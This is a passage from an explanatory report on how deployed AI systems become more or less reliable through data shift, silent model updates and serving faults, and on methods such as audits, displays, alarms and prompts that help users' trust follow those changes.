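A deployed system can become less reliable because its inputs change, the provider changes the model, or something goes wrong in serving (running the model and returning its answers). The table applies these causes to the circuit-board program, assuming the supplier runs it remotely.

| Cause | In the factory | Typical shape |
|---|---|---|
| Data shift: inputs no longer resemble the training data | A new design of board gradually replaces the old one | Drift, or a step if conditions change suddenly |
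| Model update: the provider changes the model | The supplier switches to a new version overnight | Step change, up or down, that differs between kinds of board |
| Serving fault: a working model runs incorrectly | One of the supplier's ten servers garbles photographs | Temporary dip that affects some requests and not others |

Average reliability figures can hide whether a change was gradual or sudden. If a provider moves a few more users to a worse version each day, average reliability falls gradually, although each user sees a sudden drop. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) distinguishes temporary fluctuations in performance from silent updates, which can change a service permanently.

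A model's name is little help in telling whether the model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine providers disclose about changes to their models. The name "deepseek-chat", which programmers use to send requests to the Chinese company DeepSeek, covered ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed the releases in its release notes, but someone using another company's app that relied on "deepseek-chat" would have had little reason to read those notes. Seven of the nine providers also ran a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version was answering at a given time.

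In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested 189 model services from outside for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, slightly less than one per service per year. Their rule flagged only large shifts, so they probably missed smaller ones. However, these shifts do not necessarily affect how often a model is right, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. The study therefore shows that services change while keeping the same name, but it does not measure how often they get worse.

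### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a silent degradation of the company's Claude models. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong kind of server. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system shared work among servers misrouted many more requests, and the proportion peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request misrouted.

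Two more faults began on 25 August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and the other made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

Anthropic received the first user complaints in early August, before it had found any problem itself, but had difficulty distinguishing them from the ordinary variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the causes and put remedies in place by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

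Ordinary variation could hide such a fault. Suppose the right servers give good answers 90% of the time and the wrong ones 50% of the time. Sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers would lower overall reliability from 90% to about 89.7%, and an ideal observer with the earlier threshold of 4.6 would need about 80,000 checked answers to detect the change. At the 16% peak, reliability would be 83.6%, and the observer would need about 240 checked answers.

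Some users had much stronger evidence because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. In this example, a user stuck on a wrong server would see reliability fall from 90% to 50%, a drop they could detect after about nine answers. Most other users would see no change. The users who complained and those who thought the complaints were imaginary could therefore both have been judging their own experience correctly.

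The postmortem reports how many requests were misrouted but not how many answers were wrong, so readers cannot calculate how much reliability fell. The dates of complaints also give only a rough idea of the detection lag, because some people report a loss when nothing has changed, as the scratch inspectors did. Some of the complaints in early August may have come from users the fault had not affected.

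### Changes around the model in 2026

A provider can also make a system worse without altering the model itself. In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code for about six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

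- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model did before answering, to make the tool faster. It restored the old default on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have discarded the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug discarded it again at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
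- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

A person who used the tool throughout could have seen a drop in quality in early March, a further drop in late March that appeared only after long breaks, a recovery by 10 April and another drop six days later. Each change was sudden, but users encountered them at different times. Anthropic says the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation".

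The company's own tests and everyday use did not reproduce the problems at first, partly because many staff were using a different version from the public one, and because an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions. Several weeks of testing the April instruction showed no loss, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in one evaluation. If that meant a fall from 80% to 77%, an ideal observer would need about 1,700 checked answers to detect it, so users who noticed a problem within four days were either doing tasks on which the loss was larger or reacting to something else.

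A message in the product explained the March reduction in reasoning, and Anthropic later added notices to make the setting clearer, but most users kept the lower default. They may have been content with faster answers, or may not have connected the setting with code quality.

Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. One person appreciated the postmortem but still did not trust that all the issues were over. That is partly distrust of the company, which fixing the product may not remove. The quoted users were among the most dissatisfied, and nobody measured trust or use across all customers before and after the faults.

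### Updates that break familiar cases

An update can make a system more reliable overall and still leave its users worse off. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a game in which online workers sorted 150 boxes into defective and sound ones. An AI adviser suggested an answer for each box. Players who accepted it gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned them nothing.

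The adviser was right 80% of the time at first, and at that accuracy a player who always accepts its advice breaks even on average. To make money, players had to learn which boxes the adviser got wrong. Its errors followed a rule, such as failing on blue squares.

Halfway through, an update raised the adviser's reliability to 85%. One group received a compatible update, which corrected some of the old errors and introduced no new ones. Another received an incompatible update, which made errors on boxes that the old version had got right. The table shows why compatibility matters, using the game's payments and an invented set of 100 boxes. The player in this example has learned to accept every suggestion except those for blue squares.

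| | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors on 20 blue squares | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Errors on 80 other boxes | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Reliability | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Earnings if the player keeps the old rule | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Earnings once the player has learned the new errors | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

The two updates are equally reliable, but with the incompatible one the player loses almost everything until she learns where the new errors are. In the experiment, players did better after a compatible update than with no update, and worse after an incompatible one.

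The steep penalty for mistakes made new errors especially expensive. The game was also too short to show whether the gains from an incompatible update eventually make up for the losses. In the invented example, a player who has learned the new errors earns an extra 20 cents per hundred boxes. If she lost a dollar while learning, she would need 500 more boxes to win it back, but the real players had only 75 left.

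To measure compatibility, Bansal and colleagues take the cases that the old version got right and calculate the proportion that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

For the incompatible update in the table, C is 65/80, or 81%. The researchers also trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, giving the second model in each pair 25 times as much data. The second model was always better at separating the two outcomes, but C was only 40% to 76%. Those models were fairly weak, but when a system goes from 95% to 98% reliable, the new version makes only two errors per hundred cases, so it can get wrong at most two of the 95 that the old one got right.

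Even two new errors can matter if they affect the same group. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned to trust an AI system's predictions for elderly patients. If a tenth of her patients are elderly and all the new errors after an update concern them, the system's reliability for that group drops sharply, from 100% to 80%, while its overall reliability rises. Telling her that the new version is more accurate would only encourage her to keep trusting it.

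People also find it hard to judge whether an update has helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* reports an experiment in which 280 participants corrected the moves of a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. After each round of corrections, most participants watched the old and updated agents side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that updates could do harm, but when the demonstration used the board on which they had just made corrections, they chose correctly for only 42.0% of harmful updates, which is worse than chance. When the board made the difference between the agents clear, they chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

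The researchers attributed the mistakes to an assumption that feedback always helps. What people saw may also have misled them, because an update could improve the agent's play on the corrected board but worsen it on others. A programmer who tests a new model on one favourite problem could be misled in the same way.

### When the cases change

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to predict which of its more than 5 million primary-care patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Several of its offices treat the top tenth of scores as high risk. The agency trained one version of the model on data from 2016 and put it into use in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied that version to patient records for each December from 2016 to 2020.

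Among patients flagged as high risk, the proportion who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% with the 2016 scores to 14.3% with the 2020 scores. The researchers estimate that the model produced 18,288 additional false positives over this period, that is, flagged patients who neither went into hospital nor died.

The model's warnings became less dependable, yet its reliability across all patients was 89.87% in both years. Most patients are at low risk and stay well, so correct "low risk" results make up most of the overall figure. A nurse who contacts only the flagged patients would notice the decline, while a manager who looked at overall accuracy would see no change.

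Most of the fall in the share of correct warnings came from fewer patients going into hospital or dying. The proportion who did so dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the score still flagged about a tenth of all patients. The model detected nearly the same share of the patients in danger in 2020 as in 2016. If it had detected exactly the same share, about 14.4% of its warnings would have been right, which is almost the actual figure.

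The proportion of correct warnings stayed near 18% for the first three years, then fell to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores and 14.3% a year later. Kolla and colleagues attribute the change largely to the COVID-19 pandemic. But something else probably contributed, because the larger part of the fall came with the December 2019 scores, and most of the 90 days after that December had passed before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. With one score per patient per year, the data cannot show whether reliability fell abruptly or over several months.

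Staff would have had trouble noticing the fall from 18.3% to 14.3%. An ideal observer would need the outcomes of about 800 flagged patients to detect it, and each outcome can take three months to become known. One of the service's own quality measures, the proportion of high-risk patients who had a palliative-care visit, barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among those who had a visit, false positives rose from 61.2% to 69.1%. The study did not measure whether doctors and nurses trusted the score less.

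A shift can also be present from the first day of use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system for reading mammograms performed well on 115,973 stored images. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they had to reset its threshold for flagging a case because the inputs had shifted.

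Users may rely on a model more when its inputs become unfamiliar. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin studied how people use a model's advice on cases that differ from its training data. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), they found that people relied on the model more for those cases, although it performed worse on them. One possible reason is that the cases were unfamiliar to the people too. Someone unsure of her own answer has more reason to take advice, and she may not realise that the model is also less reliable on that case. The inspector could make this mistake with a board design that is new to both her and the program.

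People can contribute more when the model is weaker. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) found a clear difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases in experiments on three tasks. The paper suggests that a person and a model together are more likely to beat either alone on unfamiliar cases, because the model loses much of its advantage there. To benefit, people have to overrule the model more often, but Chiang and Yin found that they did the opposite.

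### Whether beliefs keep up with improving models

In the Dalhousie experiments, when an aid performed poorly at first and then improved, people's trust in it did not increase. Users of AI models might similarly keep judging them by mistakes that newer versions no longer make. The closest recent evidence comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which compared changes in people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy with the changes that Bayes' rule prescribes. Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only half as much as they should have.

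If a model keeps improving, such caution would make users' estimates lag further behind its reliability. If the inspection program improved from 70% to 90% over 200 boards, halving the inspector's learning rate from 0.03 to 0.015 would leave her underestimating its reliability by about 6 percentage points at the end instead of 3. This is a prediction, because the study did not test an improving model. No published experiment appears to follow the same people through successive versions of a model and compare their estimates with each version's measured reliability.

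How far beliefs lag also depends on where they start. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people relied heavily on language models from the outset, even if they had never used one, which left little room for reliance to grow with experience. Some participants learned that the model had argued for a false answer in four consecutive rounds. Their reliance fell to about the level of chance only if they were also very confident in their own answer beforehand. People who begin by overestimating a model need not revise their opinion when it improves, because its reliability moves closer to what they already believed.

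## Ways to keep trust in step with changing reliability

A user's trust can follow a change in an aid's reliability only if the user sees the aid's mistakes, realises that they have become more or less common, and acts on that. Remedies can help with each step. A factory could test more boards, show the inspector the program's running score, warn her when the score changes, or interrupt her when she keeps following the program after it has got worse. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on aids whose reliability changes during use, so much of the evidence comes from stable aids.

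### Testing a sample of answers

People can learn from outcomes how to interpret an automated aid. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's reported confidence to predict whether its answer was correct. Over repeated trials, they learned to correct for confidence that was systematically too high or too low. However, learning about a bias is easier than noticing that it has changed.

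Feedback can also fail because a person's belief doesn't change, changes too little, or changes without affecting how they use the aid. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses data on repeated AI-assisted decisions to separate inertia, where belief doesn't change at all, from learning. In the Dalhousie experiment with feedback after every image, average trust stayed flat even though participants could see every error.

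Most workplaces can't check every answer, but they can check a random sample. Suppose the inspector's program is 95% reliable, and the factory wants to find out within four weeks if it falls to 90%. The factory tests 50 randomly chosen boards a week and raises an alarm if the program got 16 or more of the 200 boards tested over four weeks wrong. At 95% reliability, this produces a false alarm in 4.4% of four-week periods. At 90%, it raises the alarm 86% of the time. If the inspector handles 250 boards a week, the factory has to test one in five.

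| Fall to detect | Boards tested per week | Mistakes that trigger the alarm | False alarms per four weeks | Falls detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% to 90% | 50 | 16 of 200 | 4.4% | 86% |
| 95% to 90% | 50 | 19 of 200 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 95% to 90% | 25 | 10 of 100 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 95% to 80% | 7 | 4 of 28 | 4.9% | 84% |

A large fall in reliability takes few checks to detect. Checking seven boards a week is enough to detect a fall to 80%, but it would be nearly useless for detecting a fall to 90%.

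These detection rates assume that reliability falls at the start of a four-week period. If it falls halfway through, only half the sample comes from the worse program, and the chance of an alarm at the end of that period drops from 86% to about 43%. The chance is about the same if reliability declines evenly from 95% to 90% over the four weeks. With a cumulative-sum test on the same boards, detection would not depend on when in the period reliability fell, but a gradual decline would still produce only weak evidence at first.

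The sample has to be random and include boards that the program rejected. If the inspector picks the boards she doubts, the error rate she finds will be higher than the program's average and will change whenever her suspicions change.

### Showing recent reliability

A display can add up the test results so that she doesn't have to remember them. The simplest version gives the program's reliability over the last N tested boards, and the choice of N matters a good deal. Chance makes the displayed figure vary with a standard deviation of

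$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N}}$$

where r is the true reliability. At 90% reliability this is 4.2 percentage points for the last 50 boards and 2.1 for the last 200. But the longer average is slower. If reliability slides by 0.1 points per board and the factory tests every board, the 50-board average runs about 2.5 points behind and the 200-board average about 10. A short window therefore suits a step and a long one suits a very slow drift. A line marking the program's reliability at installation would help with drift in either case, because it gives the inspector a standard that does not decline along with the program.

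Tan and colleagues recommend displays of trends but did not test one. Some older evidence supports the general approach. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) cites a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which continually updating people on a system's confidence improved both their trust calibration and their joint performance with the system.

More recent results are less encouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of decision support by measuring how much more often people followed an AI's correct suggestions than its wrong ones. A chart of the AI's past performance slightly reduced this difference, though not significantly, and the paper suggests that the chart led people to rely more on the AI even when it was wrong. This may be because a record of 80% accuracy can help someone decide whether to use an aid at all, but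 doesn't show which answers will be wrong.

To keep their trust in step with reliability, people need to see what the automation's advice is based on. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, Tatasciore and Loft (2025) had participants manage missions for uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Each participant worked with both high and low transparency, meaning more or less information about the automation. The study also tested feedback that told participants to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust was inappropriate. Higher transparency made people's use of the advice more accurate, sped up their decisions and lowered their perceived workload. The trust feedback did not improve accuracy, either alone or by strengthening the effect of transparency, perhaps because it gave participants no new information about the advice.

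The experiment varied transparency and feedback but not the aid's reliability, so it doesn't show that transparency helps people follow a change in reliability. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency improved accuracy and speed but also made people depend more on automation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some studies found no benefit from transparency, and that in one case people used the automation less accurately because they became biased towards agreeing with it. An inspector who agrees more readily with a program because it explains itself well is worse off if the program later gets worse but its explanations stay just as fluent.

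Continually monitoring such displays can also increase people's workload, as *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether measured reliability figures would calibrate users' trust in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) better than the agents' own statements of confidence.

### Automatic alarms

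An alarm saves the inspector from watching a chart, but somebody still has to supply the correct answers. The audit above is already such an alarm. Real falls in reliability may be rare, however, which makes a larger share of its alarms false. If reliability falls to 90% in one four-week period out of 24, the audit will catch most of these falls, but slightly more than half of its alarms will be false. A factory with twenty such programs would get a false alarm nearly every month.

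Correct answers can also arrive too late. The hospital risk score in the previous section predicted events up to 90 days ahead, so an alarm that relied on outcomes would have been up to three months behind.

Another kind of alarm compares the program's inputs with the data it learned from. It could detect on the first morning that the new lamps had changed the photographs, without anyone testing a board. But it would also go off when the factory introduced a new board design that the program handled well, and it would miss a new kind of defect that left the photographs looking normal. The hourly probes of model services had a similar limitation.

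The two kinds work better together. An input alarm is a good reason to test 28 boards that day instead of over four weeks, which would catch most falls to 80% almost at once. The inspector would then be told that the program had got worse only after somebody had checked. This arrangement is an inference from the arithmetic, which doesn't show whether people's trust would respond well to it.

### Announcing an update

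When a supplier deliberately changes a program, users don't have to infer when it changed, but they still don't know whether it got better or worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, one group received only a text notice that the agent had been updated. Averaged over many boards, about 65% of those updates improved the agent. Someone who assumed that every update helped would have been correct about two thirds of the time, so the assumption is understandable, and the updates that didn't help are hard to notice.

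Some participants compared the old and new agents on a board where the agents' scores differed most. This demonstration best exposed harmful updates, and those who saw it also ended up with better agents than those who saw a randomly chosen board. Participants' pay then depended on the next round, which they could play themselves or leave to the agent. The group that saw the largest score difference was the only one in which people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves. This group was not clearly more willing to let the agent play than people who had seen only the notice (p = .08).

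Participants did not recognise which demonstration served them best. They thought they could see what their feedback had changed more clearly on the board they had corrected, and they were equally satisfied overall. A supplier that chose demonstrations by customer satisfaction could easily choose the wrong one.

Showing the board with the largest difference between versions can be misleading, because an update that helps on most boards would look harmful if that board were one where it failed badly. Someone also has to score both versions before choosing which board to show.

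The supplier can compare two versions of the inspection program more fairly, and with less testing, by running both on the same 1,000 boards and testing only those on which they disagree. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those boards don't affect the difference in reliability. If they disagree on 60 boards, and the new version is right on 45 and the old one on 15, the new version gets 30 more boards right, a gain of 3 percentage points. The inspector most needs to see the 15 boards that the new version newly gets wrong, since she may have learned to trust the program on boards like them.

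### Prompting users who rely too much

Okamura and Yamada's method leaves users alone until their choices no longer fit the aid. Suppose r is the aid's reliability and s is the user's own success rate, with hats for the user's estimates of both. A user overtrusts the aid, by their definition, when

$$\hat r > \hat s \quad\text{and}\quad s > r$$

so the user believes that the aid is better when in fact the user is. Reversing both signs gives the definition of undertrust. Nobody has to measure the estimates, because a user who chooses the aid presumably thinks it better. The system does need to know whether r or s is larger.

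The researchers tested the method online with a simulated drone that photographed roads. At each checkpoint, participants chose whether to inspect the photograph for potholes themselves or have the drone do it automatically. They aimed to complete 22 checkpoints in eight and a half minutes. The researchers told them that people got about 75% of manual inspections right, and that automatic inspection was very reliable but could vary with the weather. An on-screen indicator always showed the automation's current reliability. Participants never saw the correct answers.

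Automatic inspection was 90% reliable for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began, the screen darkened and reliability dropped to 50%. From then on, the system prompted participants whenever they chose automatic inspection and had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints during the storm. The prompt came just after the button press. Depending on the group, it was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, an animated drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no prompts.

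The table compares the first six checkpoints with the tenth to fifteenth.

| Prompt | Chose manual, good weather | Chose manual, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Animated drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a prompt, people barely changed their behaviour despite the thunder, the dark screen and the indicator, and the increase from 15% to 22% was not significant. All four prompted groups inspected significantly more photographs themselves during the storm. The written message had the largest effect.

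The five groups did not differ significantly in correct results (p = .18), but the gain was about as large as the change in behaviour would produce. During the storm, manual inspections were right 86% of the time and automatic ones 50%, so choosing manual 63% of the time should give about 73% correct results, and choosing it 22% of the time about 58%. With only six checkpoints per person, the experiment was probably too small to confirm a real gain. The group with the written message did significantly better than the group with no prompt on a second measure, how well people distinguished roads with potholes from roads without.

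A more serious problem is that the analysis excluded 78 of the 194 participants because they strayed off the route and ran out of time. Prompts that encouraged manual inspection, which was slower than automatic inspection, could have affected who finished. The message also came close to telling people what to do, so participants may have obeyed it without revising their opinion of the drone. The researchers did not ask for trust ratings or reliability estimates.

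The system's prompts could rely on people being better than the drone in the storm because the researchers had arranged it. In the factory, audits of both the program and the inspector would have to show which was better. If the audits were out of date, the prompts would push her towards the worse choice.

### Prompting users who rely too little

In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020), Okamura and Yamada tested prompts for both too much and too little trust. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints in three blocks of eight. The weather alternated between blocks, starting good for some people and bad for others. Automatic inspection was 88% reliable in good weather and 50% in bad. Two of the four groups received a written message whenever their choices suggested either too much or too little trust.

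The groups that began in bad weather come closest to testing whether prompts can bring users back to an aid that has improved. When the weather cleared, people with prompts reduced their manual inspections from 45% to 22%, a significant change, while the drop from 46% to 32% among people without prompts was not significant. Okamura and Yamada conclude that only the prompted group adjusted its trust.

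The evidence is weaker than that, because a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not establish that the groups differ. In good weather, the groups' manual inspection rates were only 10 percentage points apart, with a standard error of 8 points on each, and the prompted group had just 14 people. The stakes were also low. People in a preliminary test got 83% of manual inspections right in good weather, compared with the drone's 88%, so using automatic inspection 10 points more often would have raised their accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

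People also learned without prompts. In the unprompted group that went through two storms, manual inspection rose from 32% in good weather to 63% in the second storm. Someone who has seen an aid fail once may recognise the next failure.

### Responding to trust itself

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in an AI assistant from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of symptoms. The assistant gave reasons for its answer when the rating was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when the rating was above 8.

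Both measures reduced reliance errors when they applied. In a further test with a real language model, people with low trust rejected 44.4% of its correct answers instead of 65.1%, and people with high trust accepted 42.4% of its wrong answers instead of 56.4%. Giving the same explanations every time helped less and sometimes did harm. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

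Srinivasan and Thomason used assistants with stable reliability. Their rule responds to how much a person trusts the assistant, not to whether that trust is deserved. If the program's reliability fell overnight, the inspector's trust would still be high, so the rule would give her reasons to doubt the program at the right time. But if reliability improved to 99%, the rule would keep giving her reasons to doubt a program that was nearly always right. The rule also requires people to rate their trust all day. The researchers tried to infer trust from the course of the interaction instead, but their estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at 0.51 at best.

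A more recent system does compare trust with an estimate of how much the AI deserves. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. When the difference between trust and the estimate passed a threshold, the chatbot showed the user a fixed warning and the language model received an extra prompt. The researchers degraded the system during use and logged 144 steps over fifteen sessions. Correcting the AI's output narrowed the difference in all six cases they observed.

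Six cases are only suggestive, and the difference between the user's trust and the machine's score can narrow either because trust falls or because the score rises. If the score rises and trust doesn't change, the correction has repaired the AI but not adjusted the user's trust. That may well be the better outcome, but it doesn't help a user whose system stays broken. The score was also flawed because it started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task, and an observer then raised or lowered it by judgement.

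Teaching people about their own judgement is not a reliable substitute. Liu reanalysed a study in which a tutorial on logical reasoning made people's self-assessments more accurate, but their performance when the AI was wrong stayed about the same.

### Matching the remedy to the change

A large, sudden fall in reliability calls for a quick response. A few tests a day will reveal the fall. The best-supported response is a written prompt that tells users which choice to reconsider, though the storm in Okamura and Yamada's experiment was much easier to notice than a silent update.

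Their kind of prompt starts late in a drift. If the inspector is right 80% of the time on her own and the program slides from 90% to 70%, she does not overtrust it by their definition until it falls below 80%. Until then she is right to prefer the program, but she may already overestimate its reliability. Random audits against a fixed starting level work better for a drift, if the factory keeps doing them when nothing seems wrong.

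When an aid improves, a user who has given up on it may never see its new answers. A notice can give her a reason to look again. It should specify what has changed and on which cases, because she can't tell from "more accurate" whether the aid has improved on the boards that put her off. Asking her to trust the aid because of the notice alone would be unwise.

The factory could instead run a trial in which she does not have to follow the program. She inspects 50 boards by herself while the program records its own answers, and somebody tests every board. If she is right 80% of the time and the new version 95% of the time, she will make about ten mistakes and the program two or three. The program would make fewer mistakes than she does in about 98% of such trials, if their mistakes are independent. If she is right 90% of the time, that falls to about 78%, and she would have less to gain by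 using the program again.

Nobody seems to have tested such a trial with people who had abandoned an aid. Yang and colleagues found that people also credit an aid for good advice they ignored, which is a reason to expect the trial to help. But like one judge of the insect classifier, the inspector might accept that the program had improved and still leave it switched off.
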